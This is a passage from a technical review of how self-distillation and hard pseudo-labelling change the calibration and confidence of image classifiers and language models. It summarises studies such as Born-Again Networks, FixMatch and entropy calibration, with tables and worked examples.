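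They then trained on the selected responses for four promising model-task pairs. The figures below compare random samples from the trained model with greedy answers from the original, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
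| Mistral-7B | MATH (competition problems) | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These numbers are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked pairs that had already done well without training, searched over training settings, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Still, greedy answers are a demanding baseline for random samples, and beating them means that training did more than make the model repeat its greedy answers. The average log-likelihood of the responses also rose in all four cases, by 1.5 to 48.3 on the paper's scale. The experiments do not compare confidence with accuracy, so they don't show whether the added confidence was justified. Some of it may have been on MATH, where Phi-3.5-Mini gained most in both likelihood and accuracy. The researchers note that likelihood was a noticeably poorer guide to whether an answer was right on GSM8K.

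## Does self-distillation improve calibration in image classifiers?

Soft-target self-distillation involves no selection, and a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy and calibration. In practice, students are usually a little more accurate than their teachers, and in several experiments they are much better calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from making overconfident networks less confident. How much less confident a student becomes depends partly on whether the loss applies the temperature to the teacher alone or to both networks.

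### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, set out the procedure that later studies build on. The researchers first train a network on labelled images in the ordinary way. They then take a second network of the same architecture, give it new random weights, and train it on the same images to match the first network's softmax outputs. The second network can teach a third, and so on. The general form of the loss has a mixing weight $\alpha$ and a temperature $T$:

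$$L = -\alpha \ln p_y \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_k q_k^{(T)} \ln p_k$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $p_k$ is the student's probability for class $k$, and $q_k^{(T)}$ is the teacher's probability at temperature $T$. In the basic born-again procedure, $\alpha$ is 0 and $T$ is 1, so the student trains without the true labels.

The loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals a blend of the true label and the teacher's distribution, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.7, the student's target for that class is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Training on the hard label alone would keep raising the student's probability towards 1, but training on the blend lowers it if it goes above 0.88.

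On CIFAR-100, the students of four DenseNets (a family of image networks) had test errors 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers'. The largest drop was from 18.25% to 16.95%. Adding the true labels back into the loss made the gains smaller. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, five of eight students improved and three got slightly worse. Further generations of students gave inconsistent gains that soon levelled off.

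In one control experiment, the researchers shuffled the teacher's probabilities for every class except its top one, so that the runner-up for a picture of a cat might be "truck". Students trained on these scrambled targets still beat their teachers by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on which wrong classes get the remaining probability, and may come from how confident the target is for each image.

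Furlanello and colleagues did not measure calibration. The closest they came was on a text dataset, where a language model's perplexity, the exponential of its log loss, fell from 71.87 to 68.56 after one generation. (There the procedure worked only with the true labels in the loss.)

### Ten generations on CIFAR-100

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, ran the chain for ten generations with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-100. Each generation trained for 150 epochs with $\alpha = 0$ and $T = 1$. Test accuracy generally rose over the generations, and test log loss clearly fell. They took the lower log loss as a sign that born-again training can improve calibration.

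They also measured two properties of the teachers' predictions on the training images, and both increased. *Predictive uncertainty* is the average entropy of the predictions. *Confidence diversity* is how much the probability of the true class varies from image to image, which they measured as the entropy of that probability's distribution over the training set.

In a two-class example, one teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on every image, while another gives it 0.9 on half the images and 0.6 on the other half. Both have an average entropy of 0.50 nats, so their predictive uncertainty is the same, but only the second teacher distinguishes easy images from hard ones.

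To test whether that distinction helps the student, Zhang and Sabuncu trained one teacher and then a single generation of students at different temperatures, again without the true labels. Raising the temperature improved accuracy far more than ten generations at $T=1$ had. Entropy kept rising with temperature, but confidence diversity levelled off and accuracy stopped improving after about $T = 2.5$. Log loss fell at first and then rose again at high temperatures, probably because the targets had become too unconfident. Temperature changes entropy and confidence diversity at once, so this single sweep shows only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that more entropy is always better.

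In their theoretical account, the teacher acts as a prior. Because some images are ambiguous, they assume that each image has its own true distribution over labels and that the dataset contains one draw from it. One draw is too little to estimate a distribution well, so they combine it with a prior. If the prior is the same uniform distribution for every image, the resulting loss is *label smoothing*, a standard technique that moves a fixed share of each hard label's probability evenly onto all the classes. If the prior comes from a trained network's prediction for that image, the result is nearly the distillation loss above. The derivation also gives each image its own weight, which the researchers dropped because it made little difference. As the temperature goes to infinity, the teacher's prediction becomes uniform and distillation turns into label smoothing.

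The account explains why a teacher's targets could be better than hard labels, but it doesn't guarantee a good prior. A teacher that is wrong about which images are ambiguous, or how ambiguous they are, will pass those errors on to the student.

### Log loss and calibration error

A falling log loss doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because log loss also falls when accuracy rises. For example, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 75% of the time has a log loss of 0.570, scoring each answer as right or wrong. If retraining raises its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 88%, its log loss falls to 0.566, although its overconfidence has doubled from 5 points to 10. The same could in principle have happened in the ten-generation run, although the rising entropy makes that less likely.

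Zhang and Sabuncu tested calibration directly by comparing the expected calibration error (ECE) of classifiers trained with ordinary hard labels, label smoothing and self-distillation. They trained ResNet and DenseNet models on CIFAR-100, photographs of 200 bird species, and a reduced version of ImageNet, with five runs each and one generation of distillation. To make label smoothing and self-distillation comparable, they chose the teacher's temperature so that the true class had an average target of about 0.85 under both. Both methods lowered ECE compared with hard labels, and self-distillation generally lowered it much more than label smoothing did.

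Both methods helped, as you would expect if the baseline networks were overconfident, like the CIFAR-100 networks of Guo and colleagues. Softening an overconfident network's predictions lowers its ECE until the network becomes underconfident, whether or not the softening carries any information about the images. Self-distillation's advantage over label smoothing is more interesting, because the targets had the same average softness in both methods.

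The researchers also tried *Beta smoothing*, a method with no separate teacher that smooths an image's label more when the network being trained is less confident about that image. It also generally gave lower ECE than label smoothing. Results generally got worse when they assigned the same amounts of smoothing to images at random, so which images get the softer targets seems to matter. Still, networks trained on equally soft labels may not be equally confident on test images. Fitting a temperature to every network after training would show how much of the remaining difference comes only from the overall scale of the logits.

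### Softening the teacher alone

Standard distillation, in which a large teacher trains a smaller student, divides the logits of both networks by the temperature during training. Zhang and Sabuncu divided only the teacher's logits. In an appendix, they compared the two methods using ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The students' ECE was almost identical to the teacher's when they divided both networks' logits, and generally much lower when they divided only the teacher's.

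The reason is simple algebra. If both sets of logits are divided by $T$, a student matches its teacher when

$$\frac{z_{\text{student}}}{T} = \frac{z_{\text{teacher}}}{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}}$$

If both the teacher's and the student's logits are divided by the temperature $T$ during training, a student that matches the teacher has the teacher's original confidence at test time, when the temperature is removed. If only the teacher's logits are divided, the student matches the teacher when $z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}}/T$, so it still gives the softened distribution at test time. For the four options used earlier, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, and a temperature of 2, the first student would give the top option a probability of 0.61 and the second would give it 0.43.

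So a good part of the calibration gain is temperature scaling built into the student's weights. Guo and colleagues got a similar correction by fitting a single temperature after training. The distillation temperature can be too high, however. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and temperatures above 3, the students' ECE was relatively large, probably because they had become underconfident. At $\alpha = 0.4$ and $T = 4$, accuracy was very good but ECE was poor, so a developer who tuned the temperature for accuracy alone could easily end up with a badly calibrated model.

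More recent work supports this explanation. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled between networks of different sizes or designs on CIFAR-100. They used a temperature of 4 on both networks, then tested an extra temperature of 1.5 on the teacher alone. They report the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately, and the table adds them together.

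| Teacher and student | Extra teacher temperature | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | none | 11.2% | 11.1% | 75.33% |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 75.85% |
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | none | 9.3% | 16.9% | 72.69% |
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 2.9% | 8.7% | 73.66% |

In the first pair, a 40-layer network teaches a 16-layer network of the same family. This is close to self-distillation because the two have nearly the same accuracy. The student's calibration matches the teacher's almost exactly, whether good or bad. This suggests that matching soft targets mostly preserves calibration, and that the improvement comes from correcting the teacher's calibration first.

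In the second pair, the student is much less accurate than its teacher. Without the extra temperature, nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, so mean confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. This is about 89% for the teacher, which is right 79% of the time, and about 90% for the student, which is right 73% of the time. The student acquired the teacher's high confidence despite being less accurate. A student with the same architecture as its teacher usually avoids this problem because it ends up at least about as accurate.

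Calibration can also depend on whether the student sees images of the same quality as the teacher does. In *Teacher Network Calibration Improves Cross-Quality Knowledge Distillation*, Čuk, Senge and colleagues (2023) used a teacher that saw full-size ImageNet photographs to train a smaller student that saw shrunken copies. On images 56 pixels wide, the students were clearly overconfident, with much lower entropy than networks trained directly on labels, because the teacher's certainty was reasonable only for sharp images.

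Raising the temperature from 10 to 20 reduced the students' ECE on images up to 112 pixels wide. This is slightly puzzling because Čuk and colleagues applied the temperature to both teacher and student, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly should learn the same thing at either temperature. The improvement may have occurred because a higher temperature also weakens the distillation part of their loss, roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, which gives the true labels more weight.

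### Repeated distillation as regularisation

Temperature can't explain why the networks in the ten-generation run became less certain from one generation to the next, because $T$ was always 1. The best candidate explanation from theory is regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler functions. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed this for a regression problem in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. The learner finds the smoothest function that fits the training labels to within a fixed average squared error, and each new round uses the previous function's predictions as its labels.

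The training labels can be split into patterns, some smooth and some jagged. Fitting multiplies each pattern by

$$\frac{d}{d+c}$$

where $d$ is large for patterns the learner finds simple, and $c$ measures the strength of the regularisation. Suppose $c = 1$, and take a simple pattern with $d = 9$ and a complicated one with $d = 1$. The first model keeps 90% of the simple pattern and 50% of the complicated one. The third model in the chain keeps 73% and 12.5%, and the tenth keeps 35% and 0.1%. In the actual theory $c$ also grows each round, because the targets shrink while the allowed error stays the same, so the decay speeds up. Eventually a function that is zero everywhere fits the targets well enough, and the solution collapses.

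If the complicated patterns are mostly noise, losing them helps at first. Later rounds remove real structure, and the model underfits. Mobahi and colleagues found the same progression in neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over ten or so rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell steadily, while test accuracy rose and then declined. They saw this with both squared error, which the theory covers, and cross-entropy, which it doesn't.

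Repeated distillation shrinks some patterns much faster than others, so unlike a temperature, it can change which answer comes first and which answers are the most confident. It could improve both discrimination and overall confidence, or damage both. It also doesn't automatically stop when confidence matches accuracy. If an overconfident classifier loses confidence each round, it will probably become well calibrated before it becomes underconfident, but this is an extrapolation because Mobahi and colleagues measured only accuracy.

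Two further results from Zhang and Sabuncu fit the regularisation account. The students' accuracy advantage shrank as the training set grew, and also when the students were trained with stronger weight decay, a standard regulariser that penalises large weights. Weight decay can therefore provide some of the benefit of self-distillation with less computation, though how much is unclear even in theory. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) prove that in linear regression, optimally tuned self-distillation beats optimally tuned weight decay under some conditions and gives no improvement under others.

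### Wrong labels

If self-distillation works by removing noise, it should help most when many labels are wrong. Das and Sanghavi tested this by randomly corrupting a share of the training labels. They trained only a final classification layer on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-34, and they trained the students only on the teacher's soft labels. The table gives the student's test accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

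| Share of labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

Self-distillation gave no gain with clean labels, unlike in the born-again experiments, perhaps because a single layer on fixed features has much less room to overfit. With half the labels corrupted, making $\alpha$ negative worked even better. This made the loss push the student away from the given labels, and it raised the gain on Caltech-256 from 8.54 to 10.04 points.

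Their theory for two-class problems shows how self-distillation can overcome wrong labels and still leave a model poorly calibrated. Within a certain range of noise, and under strong assumptions about the data, the teacher gets every mislabelled training example wrong and the student gets them all right. The student does this by moving its predictions closer together, which also lowers its confidence on correctly labelled examples. Because it is right every time but less than certain, it is underconfident.

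This would happen with noisy labels even without distillation. If 40% of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped at random, a model that learns the label frequencies perfectly assigns the right class a probability of 60%, but its predictions are right 100% of the time. Distillation can't improve its accuracy, and any further softening makes it more underconfident. The experiments measured only accuracy, but they give good reason not to expect accuracy and calibration to improve together.

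### Does a longer chain help?

In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out that many teachers in earlier studies were weak for their time. They trained stronger ones, and a single round of self-distillation still usually improved accuracy. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.30% to 77.73%, and from 78.22% to 80.71% with heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Further rounds gave no steady improvement. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet-18's accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then 95.58%, then 95.62% over three rounds.

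Pham and colleagues also tested the born-again ensemble, which averages the outputs of successive generations and had given Furlanello and colleagues their lowest errors. On CIFAR-10, they compared it with an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, each trained from scratch on the true labels. The ordinary ensemble was more accurate at every mixing weight they tried, though the gap narrowed as the true labels got more weight. Each student's logits were closer to its teacher's than in the previous round, so later networks added less and less diversity to the ensemble. This evidence suggests that a developer with enough compute to train three networks would get a more accurate ensemble by training them independently than by distilling them in sequence.

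Neither study measured the ensembles' calibration. But the fluctuating accuracies are a reason for caution about the smooth improvement over ten generations that Zhang and Sabuncu found, which came from one architecture and one dataset. (Repeated rounds in language models raise further problems, because each model there also generates the next one's training text.)

### Teachers with little uncertainty to pass on

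A teacher can pass on uncertainty only if it is uncertain about the images used to teach the student, which are usually the images it was trained on itself. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. Near-certainty is well calibrated on those images because the teacher is right every time. The student learns this confidence and carries it over to new images, on which it may be right only three quarters of the time. In Mobahi and colleagues' theory, a teacher that fits its labels exactly passes on nothing new, so every later round reproduces the same model.

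In practice, teachers don't fit the training labels exactly, and a temperature can magnify the small remaining uncertainty. If a teacher gives the true class 0.999 and one rival 0.001, a temperature of 4 turns these into 0.85 and 0.15. This may be why one generation with a well-chosen temperature improved accuracy more than ten generations without one. But the 0.85 depends as much on the developer's choice of temperature as on what the teacher learned about the image, so developers need to check it against held-out labels before treating it as a probability.

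Without such softening, a near-certain teacher's targets are almost the same as hard labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two kinds of target directly, though outside image classification. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were calibrated against the true labels. Students trained only on the teacher's top answer were not, but their confidence matched how often they agreed with that answer, including when it was wrong.

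## Why does training on hard pseudo-labels make classifiers overconfident?

Self-training can also make image classifiers much more overconfident when it uses *pseudo-labels*, which are hard targets that a classifier assigns to unlabelled images. For example, a developer with a few hundred labelled photographs and many thousands of unlabelled ones can take the classifier's most probable class for each unlabelled photograph and train on it as if it were the true label. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) did this with deep neural networks. It trained a network on labelled and unlabelled images together and recomputed the pseudo-labels at every weight update. The unlabelled images' contribution to the loss started at zero and grew slowly.

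On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Lee used 600 labelled images and treated the rest as unlabelled. Pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%, and the average entropy of the test predictions fell from 0.0317 to 0.0114. The network became more accurate and more certain, but Lee did not measure whether the added certainty matched the added accuracy.

### The gradient for one unlabelled image

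Suppose a classifier gives an unlabelled image a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "lynx". With cross-entropy loss $L$ and a target distribution $q$, the gradient for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. The hard pseudo-label is $q = (1, 0)$, so the gradient is $(-0.4, 0.4)$. An update raises the logit for "cat" by 0.4 units and lowers the one for "lynx" by 0.4. If each update acted directly on the logits with a step size of one, the probability of "cat" would go from 0.6 to 0.77, 0.84 and 0.88 in three steps. The gradient shrinks along the way, but it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. The true label doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation.

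If the target is soft and equals the classifier's own current distribution, 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient is zero and the classifier doesn't change. If a teacher instead gives the image 0.7 and 0.3, the first update raises the logit for "cat" by only 0.1, and the gradient is zero once its probability reaches 0.7.

Hard targets alone don't have to cause overconfidence, however. Suppose a classifier can't tell ten images apart and gives each a 0.6 probability of "cat", when six are cats and four are lynxes. With true labels, each cat raises the "cat" logit by 0.4 and each lynx lowers it by 0.6. The increases and decreases both total 2.4, so they cancel and the classifier stays at the correct 60%. With pseudo-labels, all ten images are labeled "cat" and raise the logit by 4.0 in total. Confidence rises because pseudo-labels always match the classifier's top answer, so no image lowers the logit as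 the lynxes did with true labels.

### Entropy minimisation

The idea of making a classifier more certain about unlabelled data is older than deep learning. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), proposed maximising

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ln p_y \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H(p)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. They identified the self-training of the time as the special case $\lambda = 1$, and Lee later described pseudo-labelling as equivalent to entropy minimisation.

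Minimising entropy and training on hard pseudo-labels have the same end point but different gradients. For the image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, minimising entropy moves each logit by about 0.10, a quarter of what the hard label does. At 50–50 it doesn't move them at all. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, show that when the pseudo-label agrees with the network's current top class, the hard-label loss is the *min-entropy*, $-\ln \max_k p_k$. Its gradient is largest on the images where the network is least certain, which are also the most likely to have a wrong pseudo-label. They argue that this makes early mistakes hard for later training to undo.

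### Confirmation bias

When a network overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels, researchers call it *confirmation bias*. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured its effects on CIFAR-10. They trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs, then on all the images for 400 epochs, with new pseudo-labels after each epoch. They also tried two remedies. One, *mixup*, blends pairs of images and their labels, so that a target might be 70% cat and 30% truck. The other includes at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The table gives error on validation images.

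| Training | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Networks trained only on the labelled images had test errors of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images when there were 500 labels, but much better when there were 4,000. This comparison is rough because the labelled-only networks also had extra data augmentation and another regulariser. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds more confirmation bias when labels are scarce, and suggests that most of the overfitting may happen early in training.

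Arazo and colleagues tracked how far the network's predictions on misclassified images were from uniform. The network's certainty about these mistakes rose sharply during training, and mixup reduced it. They didn't report ECE.

Their pseudo-labels were soft, but the loss also contained an entropy penalty that pushed each prediction towards a single class. Soft targets give little protection against overconfidence if another part of the loss sharpens the predictions. With both remedies in place, they varied the weight of this penalty. With 500 labels, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 2 gave errors of 23.5%, 13.7%, 14.7% and 25.9%, so a moderate penalty helped a lot, but a large one undid the gain. With 4,000 labels, the error stayed between 6.9% and 8.8%.

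### Training on confident predictions

One precaution is to keep a pseudo-label only when the network is confident in it. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, typically requires a confidence of at least 0.95. If the network were calibrated, at most 5% of the kept labels would be wrong.

FixMatch keeps a pseudo-label only if the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95. Training on the same image would hardly change the network, since the gradient on the class's logit could be no larger than 0.05. FixMatch therefore takes the label from a lightly altered copy of the image and trains on a heavily distorted copy. If the network gives the class a probability of only 0.6 on the distorted copy, the gradient is 0.4.

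The precaution fails when the network is already overconfident. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that when FixMatch made predictions on CIFAR-100 with more than 90% confidence, it was right less than 65% of the time. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled data still had wrong pseudo-labels. The table shows their results for FixMatch and for the same networks trained with every label. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the mean confidence if all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

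| Dataset | Labels per class | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 55.6% | 35.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 70.1% | 21.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.1% | 15.7% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | all | 80.6% | 6.8% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.7% | 5.4% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 95.7% | 2.7% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 95.4% | 2.2% | 98% |

On CIFAR-100, FixMatch's confidence is about the same at 56% accuracy as at 77%. A confidence threshold can't correct this because it relies on the same inflated scores. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* (2026) describes this self-reinforcing overconfidence in networks that outline organs in scans, and notes that confidence alone cannot detect it.

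Mishra and colleagues compared pseudo-label methods with a baseline network trained only on the same few labelled images. This is a fairer test of the effect of pseudo-labels than a comparison with a network trained on every true label, which also has far more correct data. On CIFAR-100, three pseudo-label methods were more accurate than the baseline but worse calibrated. In their results for one class of STL-10, another set of photographs, the largest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 in the baseline to nearly 12.5 with pseudo-labels.

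### Softening and filtering the labels

In *Confidence Regularized Self-Training*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2019) tried to limit overconfidence in networks trained on labelled synthetic images and then adapted to unlabelled real ones. In each round, the developer takes the network's most confident predictions within each class as pseudo-labels and retrains the network on them. The researchers tested two ways of softening this process.

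One remedy replaces the hard label with a soft one. In the simplest case, the soft label is the network's own distribution at a chosen temperature, so at a temperature of 2 the cat image would get a target of 0.55. The other remedy keeps the hard label but penalises outputs that are far from uniform. One version of this penalty is provably equivalent to label smoothing. With two classes and a penalty weight of 0.1, the labelled class's probability would stop rising at 0.95, whether it started at 0.6 or 0.9. This prevents extreme confidence but, unlike the soft label, doesn't preserve any difference between easy and ambiguous images.

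Both methods were more accurate than hard labels on VisDA17, which has 12 classes and about 55,000 real images, and combining them was more accurate still. Two other penalties did slightly worse than hard labels, so not every form of softening helps. These comparisons show that less extreme targets can reduce mistakes, but they didn't measure how well the final confidence matched accuracy.

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve et al., 2021) kept the hard labels and made the filter stricter. It attributed many of the wrong pseudo-labels that pass a confidence threshold to poor calibration. Its method runs the network several times on each image with random units switched off, and accepts a label only if confidence is high and varies little between runs. It also uses negative labels, such as "not a truck", when the network gives a class very low probability. The method greatly reduced the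 number of wrong labels in training, and the predictions it selected were better calibrated. But the selected labels were still hard, so the gradient still pushed their probabilities towards 1, and the network may not be better calibrated after training.

More recent methods try to correct calibration during training and do report ECE. Mishra and colleagues penalised large gaps between the top logit and the others on unlabelled images. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, this lowered FixMatch's ECE from 27.8% to 21.6% and its error from 31.3% to 27.6%. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels, and error fell in 16. Rahman and colleagues blended easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones. With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, this cut FixMatch's ECE from 21.2% to 12.7%. Despite these improvements, both networks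 remained badly overconfident.

*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) adjusts the softness of labels during training to match accuracy on held-out images. If held-out predictions with about 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, labelled images predicted with that confidence get a target of 0.7 for their true class. Fitting a temperature after training would be simpler, but *CaliMatch* points out that it can't undo the wrong labels a network has already learned. *CoVar* (2026) argues that a single confidence number is too crude because it ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

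Better calibration during training may also make a network more accurate. Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning*, varied the settings of two methods and found that lower ECE was correlated with higher accuracy. They also tested the effect directly, which is more convincing because ECE itself depends partly on accuracy. They averaged predictions over several random versions of the network's last layer and rejected pseudo-labels on which these versions disagreed. Interventions of this kind, including averaging a network's weights over training, improved test accuracy by up to 15.9%.

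### When the higher confidence is justified

Hard pseudo-labels became popular because they often work. If the classes form well-separated clusters and the first model labels most of each cluster correctly, pushing predictions towards certainty moves the boundary between classes into the empty space between clusters. This corrects some of the first model's mistakes, so greater confidence is warranted.

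Grandvalet and Bengio tested this with two artificial clusters, varying how much they overlapped. Averaged over all settings, a simple classifier had an error of 14.9% without the unlabelled data, 14.1% with entropy minimisation and 10.4% with every label. Most of the benefit came when the overlap was small. In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so knowing which cluster a point belonged to didn't help predict its label. Cross-validation on labelled examples then set $\lambda$ close to zero, and the unlabelled data did no harm. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 would have removed this protection.

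Lee's MNIST figures also suggest that the added confidence was justified there. Without pseudo-labels, the network's average entropy was 0.0317, which implies a mean confidence of at least 97.7% if its ten outputs are treated as probabilities that add up to one (only roughly true of Lee's network). It was right 91.4% of the time, so it was overconfident by at least 6.3 points. With pseudo-labels, it was right 95.0% of the time, so it was overconfident by at most 5.0 points, even if it was certain of every answer.

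For any classifier, mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the error rate. This partly explains why FixMatch looks well calibrated on CIFAR-10, where its error with 400 labels per class is only 4.3%. Softening the labels can worsen calibration when error is this low. Rahman and colleagues added label smoothing to SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence. ECE rose from 2.2% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, probably because the network became underconfident, but fell from 19.6% to 7.9% on CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class.

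The confidence isn't justified when the pseudo-labels would often be wrong on new images and further training doesn't correct them. This can happen because the classes overlap, so no classifier could be certain, or because the first model assigned much of a cluster to the wrong class. In the second case, similar images with the same wrong label reinforce the error, and only true labels can provide evidence against it.

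### Differences from born-again networks

A born-again student is trained on its teacher's full probabilities, and the teacher's top class is almost always right because the teacher has already fitted the true labels for the same images. Pseudo-labels are given to images that have no true labels, so they are wrong about as often as the classifier is wrong on new images. The majority-vote labels used to train language models have the same weakness.

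Born-again students also train on every image, including those their teachers classify with low confidence. Pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold removes such images, so the network rarely trains on unlabelled examples that warrant a moderate probability.

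## Is lower output entropy the same as overconfidence?

Self-training often lowers a language model's output entropy, and it is tempting to read this as growing overconfidence. But entropy, unlike overconfidence, doesn't depend on which answers are right. When researchers say that training has "sharpened" a model, they can mean any of four changes:

- The model words its answers in fewer ways.
- It gives fewer different final answers.
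- It gives its top answer a higher probability.
- It gives its top answer a higher probability than its accuracy justifies.

Only the last is miscalibration. The others can happen without it and, to some extent, without each other. For example, if a model's probabilities for three answers change from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, its answers become less varied and its entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.67 nats, but its confidence in the top answer stays at 0.6.

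Wording adds entropy of its own. If every text expresses exactly one answer, then

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{answer})$$

so the entropy of a model's texts can fall a long way while the frequencies of its answers stay the same.

The table gives three invented cases, in which confidence means the share of samples that give the model's most common answer. In the first two, a model answers yes-or-no questions, and training raises its confidence from 60% to 80%. In the third, a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and words each in four equally likely ways. After training, it uses only one wording for each answer.

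| What happens in training | Entropy | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises at least as much as confidence | 0.67 → 0.50 | 60% → 80% | 55% → 80% | +5 → 0 points |
| Accuracy rises much less than confidence | 0.67 → 0.50 | 60% → 80% | 55% → 60% | +5 → +20 points |
| Only the wording narrows | 2.00 → 0.61 | 70% → 70% | 70% → 70% | 0 → 0 points |

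Entropy falls by the same amount in the first two cases, although calibration improves in one and gets much worse in the other. It falls most in the third case, where calibration doesn't change. A researcher who measured confidence by the probability of the most likely text would still see it rise from 17.5% to 70% in that case.

In real training runs, several of these changes often happen together. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems during training. As training went on, the solutions became less varied in their final answers, arithmetic steps and meaning.

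Entropy and overconfidence don't always move together, though. When Sumit and colleagues trained their Qwen model on two samples per question instead of one, the entropy of its generated answers fell by about a third over four rounds. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions started out calibrated and ended 6.9 points too low. The entropy and confidence came from different kinds of question, which probably explains part of the difference, but many papers that report only entropy leave the same gap between what they measure and the model's confidence.

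### Entropy compared with log loss

Entropy says more about overconfidence when there is something to compare it with. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare it with log loss on text written by people. A model $\hat p$ is *entropy calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(y)\bigr] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(y)\bigr]$$

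where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, or how improbable it finds its own text on average. The right side is how improbable it finds human text.

The yes-or-no cases show how this relates to ordinary calibration. If a model always has confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, then

$$\text{log loss} - \text{entropy} = (c-a)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

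For any $c$ above one half, entropy is below log loss exactly when the model is overconfident. In the second case of the table, the trained model has an entropy of 0.50 and a log loss of 0.78, while in the first case both are 0.50. With many levels of confidence, overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others, so entropy calibration doesn't guarantee that each level matches the model's accuracy. For long texts, entropy calibration also measures wording and style at least as much as facts.

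Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and competition programming. The models' entropy was too *high*, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model learns to continue human text but has to continue its own when it generates. If it produces an odd token, the following tokens become harder to predict, and the text gradually loses coherence.

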